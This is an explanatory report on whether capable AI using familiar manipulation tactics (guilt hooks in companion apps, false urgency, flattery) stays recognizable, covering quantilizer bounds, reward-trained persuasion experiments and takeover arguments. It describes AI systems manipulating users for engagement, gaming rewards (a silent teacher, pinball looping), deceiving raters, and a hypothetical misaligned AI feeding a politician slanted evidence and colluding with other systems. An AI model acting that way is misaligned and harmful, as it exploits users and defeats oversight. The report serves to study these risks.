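# Whether human manipulation tactics stay recognizable and resistible when capable AI uses them

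## What counts as a manipulation tactic, and how language models come to know them

People have long catalogued the tactics they use to get round one another's judgement, such as flattery, guilt, invented deadlines and borrowed authority. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from a vast amount of human text that contains all of these tactics. A chatbot can therefore use them, either because someone told it to or because of how a company trained it. People disagree about how worrying this is. Some think people can defend against tactics they already know, while others think a capable model will use those tactics too well for the old defences to work, or will find new tactics.

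De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, give an example from a companion app, a chatbot marketed as a friend or partner. When the user writes that it is time to head out, the app replies, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Children use the same tactic to delay bedtime. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user on six popular companion apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye. The apps answered 37% of 1,200 such goodbyes with one of six tactics, including guilt about leaving early and hooks that play on the fear of missing out. In controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, replies of this kind made people engage up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye, and they stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

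What would have to be true for that user to be safe? The user could spot the trick, and spotting it could be enough to make them close the app. Failing that, somebody else would have to step in, such as a regulator or an app store. The anger is a bad sign for the user's own defences, because a person who resents the push and types a reply to complain about it is still typing. (An average over a sample cannot show that the people who saw through the trick were the same ones who stayed.)

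### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Here, persuasion means any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. *Must Read*, a survey of computational persuasion (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), cites a narrower definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, which counts only efforts that are both intentional and successful. Neither condition helps with chatbots, because researchers studying resistance need to count failed attempts, and nobody has settled whether a language model has intentions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a way to avoid the question of intentions by looking at what a system does and at the training that produced it.

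Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with rational persuasion. Both are likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to reduce the person's control over the decision or make the decision worse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny. The farewell hook gives the target no evidence to scrutinize.

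Deception is the kind of manipulation that creates a false belief, but much manipulation doesn't require one. For example, "You're leaving already?", another line from the companion apps, contains no false claim.

Many philosophers also require manipulation to be hidden. That would settle much of this report's question by definition, since a tactic would stop being manipulation once its target recognized it. El-Sayed and colleagues note that this requirement is disputed and leave it out of their own definition. They also borrow a more useful distinction from the bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby, between reason-bypassing influence, which works outside a person's awareness, and reason-countering influence, which stirs up an emotion or desire the person is aware of and sets it against their better judgement. Awareness is a promising defence against the first kind, but it is much less obvious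 why it should help against the second.

Argument and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a fitness coach who cites solid research on exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Jones and Bergen point to the selective use of true facts, where there may be no clear line between the two. Partly for this reason, Akbulut and colleagues separately measure propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) and efficacy (how far people's beliefs or actions change as a result). They found that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy.

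### The catalogues

A tactic is a describable way of influencing someone. The human repertoire is the set of tactics that people have used and described, and that models meet in their training text. No agreed list of it exists. Akbulut and colleagues track eight manipulative cues, which they chose with outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics as the most important threats to a person's ability to deliberate:

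- **Appeal to guilt:** making someone feel that they have acted wrongly or harmed others, including by doing nothing.
- **Appeal to fear:** exaggerating a real danger or inventing one.
- **Othering and maligning:** dividing people into an in-group and an out-group, and pinning bad traits or unfair blame on the out-group.
- **Doubt in one's environment:** undermining trust in the people and institutions that inform someone, such as the news media.
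- **Doubt in one's perception:** questioning someone's memory, abilities or view of events, up to and including gaslighting.
- **False promises:** holding out a reward that is unlikely to arrive and that the speaker has no means of delivering.
- **Social conformity pressure:** pressing someone to fall in with the norms of another person, a group or society.
- **False urgency or scarcity:** hurrying a decision by stressing that time or supply is short.

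The best-known older catalogue comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who reduced decades of research to six principles. As Bozdag and colleagues summarize them, people return favours (reciprocation), stick to their past commitments (consistency), copy others when unsure (social proof), comply with those they find attractive or similar (liking), defer to expertise or status (authority) and put a higher value on what is rare (scarcity). Only social proof and scarcity have a clear counterpart among the eight cues. The cues describe abuses, whereas Cialdini's principles explain why people comply and can be used honestly, as when a seller truthfully says that only two seats are left.

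The eight cues leave out flattery, which is probably the tactic people most associate with chatbots. El-Sayed and colleagues include it in their wider map, under trust and rapport, next to politeness, mimicry and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or praise its user beyond what the facts support). The map also includes fake expertise, anchoring someone on a first number and cherry-picking facts. So a model could score zero on all eight cues and still be highly manipulative. Newer lists are longer. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 strategies, including posing as neutral while steering towards a fixed conclusion, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) uses 17.

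Even with written definitions, people apply these labels differently. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as a judge to find the cues in conversations. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by university professors, but it matched human labellers only 57% of the time on a harder set with many borderline cases. When experts reviewed a small sample of the hard cases, they and ordinary labellers agreed no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.046, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That figure probably overstates the disagreement, because the sample was small and the set left out obvious negatives, which tends to lower such measures. Still, the claim that people know these tactics is well supported only for textbook examples. The farewell hook is itself a borderline case, since it might be false scarcity, a false promise, or neither.

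### Where a model gets its tactics

Imitation training means training a model to produce what a human would have written. The model predicts the next word in a stretch of real text, and the developer adjusts it to make the word the human actually chose more likely. Over hundreds of billions of words, the model learns whatever patterns help it predict. Some of that text is written to persuade, and a model would predict fundraising letters or scam emails badly if it could not continue them in the same style. Jones and Bergen point out that the training text also includes instruction on persuasion techniques, so the model is trained on both examples of the tactics and discussions of them.

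Language models can use manipulation tactics without being told which ones to use. Smith and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which researchers instructed models only to be persuasive, and the models used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority. This is roughly what we should expect from imitation training, since a person given the same instruction might use the same tactics.

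Reward training, by contrast, reinforces whatever replies score well, whether or not a human would have written them. The model writes a reply, a person or a program scores it, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If a company scored replies by how long the user stayed in the app, the farewell hook would score well and become more common. So would any other wording with the same effect, including wording no human had ever thought of trying.

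Jones and Bergen suggest that reinforcement learning could perhaps train a model to persuade in ways its own operators cannot understand, just as it has produced systems that play Go better than the researchers who built them. The analogy is weakened by a difference in feedback. A Go program can play itself millions of times with a clear result each time, whereas finding out whether a real person changed their mind is slow and expensive. Jones and Bergen mention cheaper signals: click-through rates, users' sentiment, agreement during a conversation, or the responses of other language models standing in for the audience. However, a model trained against a stand-in audience might learn to exploit the quirks of the stand-in rather than those of people.

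Reward training can also change which human tactics a model uses. Yue and colleagues ran 13 models through 13,000 short conversations with a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, and scored each conversation for the 15 strategies. The models never flatly denied the user's own experience or clung to an error after the user had pointed it out. They did use softer tactics, such as blurring a concept to play down a risk or blaming a problem on the user's sensitivity. Yue and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which penalizes the blunt forms heavily. That is plausible but untested, since they did not compare any model before and after such training. The simulated user also had only four turns, so it may not often have caught a model in an error that the model could then cling to. If Yue and colleagues are right, the training removed the tactics people would most easily notice and left subtler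 ones that people have also long used.

### Recognition, resistance and what capability might change

No experiment can answer a question as broad as whether people are safe from familiar tactics. It can be divided into four narrower questions: whether the tactic is one that humans already use, whether people notice it, whether noticing it makes them resist, and whether institutions can block the harm when people don't resist.

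Recognition means noticing that a tactic is in use, on oneself or on others, and resistance means not being moved by it. Smith and colleagues saw a gap between the two when they interviewed 12 people who had talked with a deliberately manipulative chatbot. One participant felt that it was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how" until labels under the messages named the behaviour. The first version of the chatbot was so overt that participants recognized the manipulation without labels, and the researchers made it subtler for their main experiment. The participants were a small, highly educated group from the researchers' own networks, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common either reaction is. They suggest, however, that recognition comes in degrees and that crude versions of a tactic are a poor test of it.

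People who recognize manipulation may also not know how to respond to it. Someone who learns that a claim is false can replace it with the correct one, but Smith and colleagues observe that someone who learns that a chatbot is manipulating them has no such replacement and must still decide what to make of its advice. They cite earlier findings that people can spot manipulation without changing their behaviour, and can even feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. Inoculation is meant to turn recognition into resistance by showing people a weakened example of a tactic in advance.

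The worry about more capable models likewise covers several different changes, and each strains a different defence.

Combination means using known tactics together or in sequence. Yue and colleagues found that the tactics followed an order in their simulated conversations. The models mostly blurred concepts and agreed with the user's mistakes in early turns, used fabricated facts and fake authority in the middle, and turned to emotional blackmail late. The prompts gave each model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, so the results show how models behave when invited to manipulate, and no real person was the target. A person who could name each of these familiar tactics separately might still miss the sequence.

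Personalization means fitting a message to information about the person receiving it. El-Sayed and colleagues rank it as the least risky of the six mechanisms they map, because good arguments also need to fit their audience. But they worry that it strengthens other tactics. Fearmongering, for example, works better on someone the model has already identified as anxious. A chatbot can adjust to each reply, persuade someone over a long conversation in steps too small to notice and, as Jones and Bergen add, ask for information it lacks. It is less clear whether tailoring makes messages much more persuasive. Jones and Bergen cite studies of targeted political messages that found only a limited advantage.

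Scale changes the number of messages and the cost of sending them, but each message stays as recognizable as it was before. If a lure fools one recipient in a thousand, sending it to a million people will fool a thousand of them, however well everyone else has learned to spot it. Scale also affects institutions because, as El-Sayed and colleagues note, no human reviews the enormous volume of conversations between people and chatbots.

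Of these changes, only novelty puts a tactic outside the human repertoire. A novel tactic could reach people through a channel that no human persuader has had, or persuade them by a mechanism that nobody has described. Defences that depend on knowing the tactic beforehand would not work against it. The target might still sense that they were being pushed, like the participant who could not say how the chatbot was doing it, but nobody could add a label to the message naming the tactic.

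## The case that familiar tactics are the safer kind

People who think familiar tactics are the safer kind argue that a model that stays within what humans already do to one another is less dangerous than one free to find whatever works, though they don't claim that flattery and guilt trips are harmless. They base this on how models learn, a mathematical limit on how far selection can push a model away from human behaviour, and how people and societies cope with tactics they have met before.

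### What an imitator has no reason to try

A model that only imitates people will not deliberately do what they would not do, though it may do so by mistake. A reward-trained model might do so deliberately, because an unusual and harmful method can still earn the reward. An imitator's fundraising letter might contain a sentence no fundraiser would write, but nothing in its training favoured that sentence for getting money out of people. Training on donations would favour such sentences if they raised more money.

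Simple games show the difference. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to maximize its video pinball score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. Another program, rewarded for leaning forward while it learned to move, leaned forward and fell over.

Chatbots are often rewarded based on people's ratings, so a model can also score well by making people overrate its work. Scott Emmons, interviewed in AXRP's episode *33* (2024), says this kind of deception occurs when a person overrates what the model did and also rates it higher than they would have rated the behaviour that was best for them. His definition does not depend on the model's intentions.

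In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter take the argument about imitation furthest. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. They argue that a model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and that an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

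Cohen and Hutter's argument is about extinction, and it works because humans don't cause extinction. But humans do manipulate each other every day, so a perfect imitator would flatter, nag and lie about as often as the people it copied. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a chatbot to be honest, though it gives some reason to expect its tactics to be recognizable, since a tactic no human has ever used would also be a poor imitation.

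One reader of Cohen and Hutter objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that no human has ruled the world because no human has been able to, so history is poor evidence of what people would do with the ability. Another reader replied that very few people would want so much power. The first said they would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take ten trillion dollars without the broad consent of others. The objection also applies to manipulation. No con artist has ever held a million patient conversations at once, surely because none has been able to, and an AI that faithfully copied a con artist might do so as soon as it could.

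A good imitator may also learn more than behaviour. The forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a flexible model trained on human decisions should learn approximately, but not exactly, the planning behind them. If the human plans only a limited time ahead and the model learns to plan without that limit, the model may pursue its goals in ways the human never would. The post expresses a lot of uncertainty about how much this matters, and Cohen and Hutter reject the argument along with five others. One of the five is that some goal-directed part of the predictor would take control of the world to predict better. They answer that such a part would only ever have seen its choices affect the computation around it, so it would not learn that it could affect anything outside. They may be right about takeover, but manipulation doesn't require it, because a model can hardly imitate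 a good salesman without learning what salesmen are trying to achieve.

### How far selection can raise the odds

Most chatbots are not pure imitators, because companies first train a model to imitate and then push it towards replies that score well. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor worked out exactly how much of one kind of pushing the safety of imitation can survive. The paper is about what Taylor called quantilizers, an idea described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where Taylor worked. Instead of taking the action with the highest score, as a maximizer does, a quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring few percent of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them.

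The bound takes only a few lines to derive. Let D(a) be the probability that a human in a given situation sends message a. Rank the possible messages by score and keep the best ones until their probabilities add up to q, say 0.01. The quantilizer picks among the kept messages in the same proportions as the human would. Their probabilities add up to q and must now add up to 1, so each one is divided by q. The discarded messages get zero. (A message that straddles the cut-off gets something in between.) If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of sending message a, then for every message

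Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that message a does, where harm is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all messages gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D) / q.

The second step doesn't use the score, so the bound holds no matter how badly the company chose it, even if the score was minutes spent in the app.

Suppose 1 human message in 10,000 is seriously manipulative, and each such message counts as one unit of harm. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer sends a seriously manipulative message at most 1 time in 100. The table shows how this limit changes with q if the model has a million conversations a day and sends one message in each.

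| Share of human messages kept (q) | Highest possible rate of serious manipulation | Most cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | every message | 1,000,000 |

Among 10,000 typical human messages, the top 1% by score is 100 messages. In the worst case, the single manipulative message is among them, which makes the rate 1 in 100. If the score had nothing to do with manipulation, the rate would stay near 1 in 10,000. But a company that scores messages by engagement should expect something closer to the worst case, because guilt and curiosity hooks worked so well at keeping people engaged in the companion-app experiments.

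Even so, the bound supports the preference for familiar tactics. A message that no human would send has D(a) = 0, so the quantilizer never sends it, however high it would score. Carey restates Taylor's proof that, if nothing limits the harm the score leaves out, any strategy that sometimes acts outside the human distribution can do arbitrarily badly. MIRI adds that quantilizing is the best available strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

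The guarantee allows the score to leave out harms, but Carey shows that the score must not leave out unlimited benefits. For example, a chatbot's reply telling a lonely user to phone a friend or see a doctor would end the chat and score badly on engagement, so the quantilizer would discard it. A human would sometimes have sent that reply, but the bound on harmful messages doesn't count its loss.

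Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, using human play as the demonstrations. In all three, the reward-maximizing program scored high on the stated goal but did badly on the real one, and the quantilizers did better on the real goal. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 did clearly better in one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. Staying close to human behaviour therefore avoided the worst results in these games, but adding selection to imitation often gained nothing.

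A language model can approximate a quantilizer with best-of-N sampling, which means writing N replies and sending the one that scores highest. This raises the probability of any given reply by at most a factor of N, because a reply can be sent only if it is among the N drafts. However, the score is a learned estimate of quality, so the highest-scoring draft may just be the one whose score is most inaccurate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses this by subtracting a penalty that grows with uncertainty about the score, so an unfamiliar reply needs a higher score to be chosen. The penalty would presumably count against novel tactics too, though the experiments cover mathematics and reasoning problems, not persuasion.

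The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is sceptical that this approach helps much. A smaller q makes a model more capable by making its behaviour less typical of the humans it copies, which weakens the guarantee at the same rate. The post also questions which humans the model is copying, since prompting it to write as a good person may produce someone who only thinks they are good. A reader replied that quantilizers only need to be safer than maximizers, and that the greater danger is an unsafe base distribution. That danger is real for manipulation, because the training text includes the work of con artists and propagandists. The figure of 1 in 10,000 might be right for a conscientious adviser but would be far too low for a telephone fraudster.

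### Volume, repetition and unfamiliar situations

The bound limits the rate of seriously manipulative messages, but the number of victims also depends on volume. In the example above, even the pure imitator sends 100 such messages a day, more than any one person could. Volume also raises the risk for individual users. At a rate of 1 in 100, someone who has 100 separate conversations has a 63% chance of meeting at least one such message, compared with about 1% at the human rate.

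*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that a small sample can easily miss rare outputs. Several models were given 313 harmful requests, answering each one once and then 10,000 times. Repeated sampling raised the number of requests with at least one harmful answer by a factor of 6 to 60. The experiment measured harmful content rather than manipulation of the user, but the statistical problem is the same. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that testers generally can't compute the exact probability of a harmful output because there are too many possible outputs, so they can only put limits on it. If they read 10,000 messages and find no manipulation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). Dividing by a q of 0.01 raises that limit to about 3 in 100.

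Repeated choices weaken the bound more than volume does. MIRI notes that Taylor's own analysis found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a con needs three messages, one after another, and a human would send each of them 1 time in 100. A human would then carry out the whole con about once in a million conversations. A model that picks each message separately from the top 1% can make every step 100 times as likely, which makes the con certain. Choosing among whole conversations would keep the rate at or below 1 in 10,000, but a chatbot has to reply before it knows what the user will write next. Yue and colleagues studied simulated conversations of this sort, in which models moved from agreement to fake authority to emotional blackmail.

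Harm can also build up across people. One adviser who leans slightly towards a political party does almost no damage, and the leanings of a thousand human advisers will partly cancel out, but a million conversations with the same model may all lean the same way. The derivation misses this because it adds up the harm of each message separately.

The remaining gap is the hardest to repair. The bound assumes that D describes what a human would do in the model's situation, but no human has been in some of those situations. Nobody has been a companion to a million people at once, or perfectly remembered everything a friend typed over two years. In such cases, the model has to extrapolate what a human would do.

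*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why guessing is dangerous. Cohen, who defends pure imitators, is also the lead researcher here, and Hutter is again a coauthor. Developers commonly restrain reward training by penalizing the KL divergence between the new model and the original imitator. Roughly, this measures how much evidence the new model's output would give a reader that the new model wrote it rather than the imitator. A small divergence is supposed to mean that the model still behaves much like the people it first copied.

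A model that stays close to an imitator of a trusted person need not stay close to the person. Suppose the person never does some terrible thing, and the imitator, unable to rule it out, gives it a probability of one in a million. A new model identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has to leave some probability on many things the person would never do, and reward training can find and amplify them. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that once something simple and unprecedented has happened, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to an idealized imitator. More training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep happening.

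Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an openly available language model. It played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, under one of two fixed limits that kept its divergence from the original model small. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks, and short turns left room for more replies. The tighter limit roughly allows behaviour that the original model would show once in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original teacher to the reward-trained one about 85% of the time under the tighter limit and 89% under the looser one.

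A silent teacher is very different from a new form of manipulation, and the theorem is about an ideal reasoner that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues say that present systems were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. But the result undercuts the most attractive feature of Taylor's bound, which is that a quantilizer built on real human behaviour never does what no human does. If the quantilizer is built on a learned imitator instead, any action to which the imitator wrongly assigns some probability can become up to 100 times as likely when q is 0.01. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it, and asks for help when too little probability is left. This restores the guarantee with high probability, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

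### What people and societies already know

The case relies on psychology, not this mathematics, to explain why a familiar tactic should do less harm than a new one once it reaches someone. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, pointed out that research on persuasion had ignored what its targets know. In their model, people gradually learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. Consumers use this knowledge to judge the seller as well as the product. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve by them. On this account, a common tactic is at a disadvantage compared with an unknown one because people may already have learned to cope with it.

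Learning about a tactic can change how people read a message. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, a set of study notes, gives the example of influencers on Instagram. Followers first took their posts for recommendations from a friend. Once they learned about sponsorship, they read the same posts as advertising and began to check other sources. Users of a companion app could likewise come to see its "before you go" message as a trick to keep them online rather than a sign of affection. However, people draw on such knowledge less when they are mentally busy or when the persuader's motive is hidden, and a chatbot that plays a devoted friend hides its maker's motive well. Experiments on inoculation address the separate question of whether people who recognize a tactic actually resist it.

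A broader defence doesn't depend on knowing any particular tactic. *Epistemic Vigilance*, by Sperber, Clément and colleagues, argues that humans rely so heavily on communication that they need protection against being misinformed, and that a set of mental mechanisms provides it. Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, develops the idea in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021). People reject messages that clash with their existing beliefs, unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. Mercier concludes that this makes people "largely immune to mass persuasion". *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, the page for Mercier's book on the subject, goes further, stating that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers fail miserably.

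If Mercier is right, people are harder to manipulate than most discussions of AI assume. But his argument gives only limited support to the idea that familiar tactics are safer, because checking claims against existing beliefs would also protect people from some new tactics. A chatbot could also get past this vigilance. A model that has given good advice on recipes and tax forms for a year has earned trust in the way Mercier describes, and it can supply arguments on any subject. Private conversations also differ from mass persuasion, even when millions of people are having them. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people resist new ideas by default but argues that Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation and deception can work. Critics can also point to historical demagogues as counterexamples.

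The optimistic case also contrasts societies with software. A flaw in a program can be exploited the same way on every copy without the program detecting it. People differ, so a trick that fools one person may fail on the next. Those it fools often find out, get angry and warn others. Journalists then describe the trick, banks and regulators respond, and it becomes less effective. Much of this has already happened for familiar tactics but hasn't started for new ones.

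This seems broadly true of frauds that empty a victim's bank account. It is much less clear for harms that the victim never discovers, such as a slow change of opinion or an extra hour a day spent with a companion app, because nobody raises the alarm. The comparison also slightly understates software's advantage. Once a developer fixes a flaw, every updated copy is safe from it, whereas each generation of people has to learn about the same scams again.

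Zeller (2026), in *How to Outsmart an AI*, applies the optimistic view to current chatbots and suggests that the familiar tools of sceptical thinking may help people resist them. Zeller's example is a fortune teller who reads the shop signs in a new village, listens in on conversations at the market and then amazes a customer by knowing their name. Sceptics call this hot reading. Scammers now gather the same sort of information from social media, and AI can automate both the research and the conversation, including looking for a new approach when one argument fails. Zeller regards the techniques as familiar and the automation as new. Someone who knows about hot reading can ask how a stranger or a chatbot came to know so much about them. It is harder to keep asking this about a chatbot they talk to every day, since they told it most of those things themselves.

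## The case that capable models will outgrow familiar defences

Critics of this optimism have two worries that people often confuse. The first is that known tactics are dangerous enough, because an AI can use them without the limits that hold back a human manipulator. The second is that training a model to persuade will lead it to tactics that humans don't use. Someone with only the first worry could accept that models trained to imitate people will use only human tactics, and still expect people's defences to fail.

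### Known tactics may be enough

Demagogues and cult leaders have won power with flattery, fear, scapegoats and false promises, tactics that people already knew about. Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans before taking power, so their opponents had years of warning. If a human could take over a country this way, the argument goes, so could an AI that merely matched the best human manipulators. It would probably work through ambitious politicians, and could advise hundreds of them at once, drop the unsuccessful ones and concentrate on the rest.

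One objection is that such leaders were mostly lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity. Defenders reply that an AI can also wait for a crisis, and that backing many candidates reduces the need for luck. This is only partly convincing, because rival candidates could have AI advisers too. Cult leaders also relied on more than words. Charles Manson used drugs and power games, and a chatbot can't easily do the same. So these cases are good evidence that warnings don't reliably protect a society from known tactics, but weaker evidence that conversation alone would be enough.

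*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), an early account of AI persuasion, describes several advantages an AI has over human persuaders. An AI can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one. It doesn't get tired, lose patience or worry about its reputation. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see them again for months, but an AI could check in as often as works best and use what it has learned from all its other patients.

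Many everyday defences depend on a manipulator's limits. Sleeping on a decision helps against a salesman partly because he has other customers to see tomorrow, but a chatbot can bring the subject up again every week for a year. Liars get caught because they forget what they told whom, which is less of a problem for a system that stores every conversation. Asking a friend for a second opinion works badly if the friend has been asking the same chatbot.

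The labour a con requires also protects people. Suppose a con takes 20 hours of conversation and works on 1 person in 200. A human con artist would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, for each success, so most people are safe because they aren't worth the effort. If an AI could hold the same conversation for a dollar, each success would cost $200, and far more people would be worth targeting.

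Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, applies a similar idea to trust. People judge a speaker partly by signs that take effort to produce, such as fluent explanations, which suggest understanding, and close attention, which suggests care. A language model produces both with almost no effort. People have learned to discount an advertiser's praise of a product because anyone can say such things and the advertiser obviously wants a sale, but a chatbot's attentive replies seem to take effort, and the chatbot has no visible stake in the outcome. Maynard offers this as a hypothesis about AI that is meant to be helpful, but a manipulative system would benefit from the same misplaced trust.

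Some experimental evidence suggests that human limits matter. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI's lead over coached elite debaters disappeared when the AI was limited to human writing speed and message length. But the experiment tested policy arguments, so it doesn't show that lifting those limits makes guilt trips or false urgency work better.

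The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a persuasive AI could act more like a trusted adviser than a salesman. It imagines a politician whose AI has given excellent advice for a long time and now says that a trusted human adviser is disloyal. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank report criticizes his record, and constituents are emailing about an issue he said to ignore, but much of this evidence traces back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments available. Every tactic here is old, but few of the courtiers who used them against rivals also wrote the king's letters and chose what he read.

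The post deliberately assumes a bad case, in which the AI is trying hard to deceive and different AI systems may collude. Competing systems might expose the lie, but the post doubts they would do so reliably. It adds that politicians who check everything will fall behind those who trust their AI. This seems right as long as the AI is usually correct, which is also when trusting it is most reasonable.

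Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are hard to fool, gave a different reason for calm in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that persuasion is limited by attention, since nobody will read another thousand articles on a subject. He accepted that long personal conversations can change minds but found it hard to imagine how to scale them up. Chatbots have largely removed that difficulty, because hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to them every week. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, agrees that the important change is the scale of conversation, but welcomes it because the models persuade mostly by citing evidence and making arguments. That is a fair description of models that someone has asked to argue a case, but it is less reassuring about a model whose maker gets paid for keeping people online.

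### How training could leave the human repertoire

The worry about novel tactics depends on repeated reward training. The developer tries a batch of messages on real or simulated people, trains the model to write more like the ones that worked, then does the same with the new model's messages. No step favours tactics that people could name over ones they couldn't.

Repeated selection can make a very rare message common. Under Taylor's bound, keeping the top 1% of messages once makes any particular message at most 100 times as likely. If the developer trains the model to imitate those messages and then selects again, the limit rises to 10,000 times, and after six rounds it is a trillion. A message that the original model would have sent once in a trillion conversations could then become the standard reply. In practice, the developer can select only messages that the model actually writes,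 so the model would have to get there through intermediate messages, each a little stranger and more effective than the last. If only very strange messages work better than familiar ones, the model will probably stay with familiar tactics.

Meta has run part of this loop on real people. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model on past adverts that differed only in their wording, to predict which version got more clicks. They then rewarded a language model for writing adverts that scored highly. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, the click rate was roughly 3.3% with the rewarded model and 3.1% with one that only imitated selected adverts.

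Familiar tactics are enough to explain a gain of that size, and the setup made new ones unlikely. Jiang and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the imitator, ran only one round of training on historical data, and left human advertisers to choose which texts to use. They suggest that a system with live feedback could try formats absent from the historical data, and perhaps discover new trends.

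In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write competing sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different biographies chose between the competing texts, and El and Zou trained each model on the majority's choices. Some familiar kinds of manipulation became more common. For example, one model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, although the other model's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

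In the sales task, the improvement carried over to real people, who preferred one trained model's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Misrepresentation can't explain much of this, because training raised it only from 2.3% to 2.6% of the model's pitches. Better copywriting is the obvious explanation for the rest, but El and Zou checked only for a short list of known harms, so they would not have noticed if the model had used an unfamiliar tactic.

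### Why persuasion is harder to search than mathematics

In other fields, AI has already found things that humans had missed. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. If AI can find a proof that mathematicians could not find in 35 years, perhaps it can also find ways of influencing people that salesmen and propagandists have not found.

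As with Go, the difference in feedback weakens the analogy. OpenAI had its proof in a computer-checkable language the day after the models found it. Meta's trial took ten weeks to detect a 0.2-percentage-point difference in click rate, and clicks were a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a clean signal. Telling a click rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3% takes about 120,000 views of each version by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level).

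Changes of mind take even more effort to measure. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. If people's attitude changes have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a one-point difference between two approaches would take about 6,300 conversations for each, or nearly 3,000 hours of people's time in total. Training can combine many weak signals without settling every comparison, but it still needs a lot of them.

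A company with a million conversations a day could quickly collect a large sample, but its records would show whether users stayed or clicked, and rarely what they believed a month later. New tactics therefore seem more likely to appear first for holding people's attention than for changing their beliefs. Unlike a correct proof, a tactic can also stop working once it becomes common, because people adapt to it.

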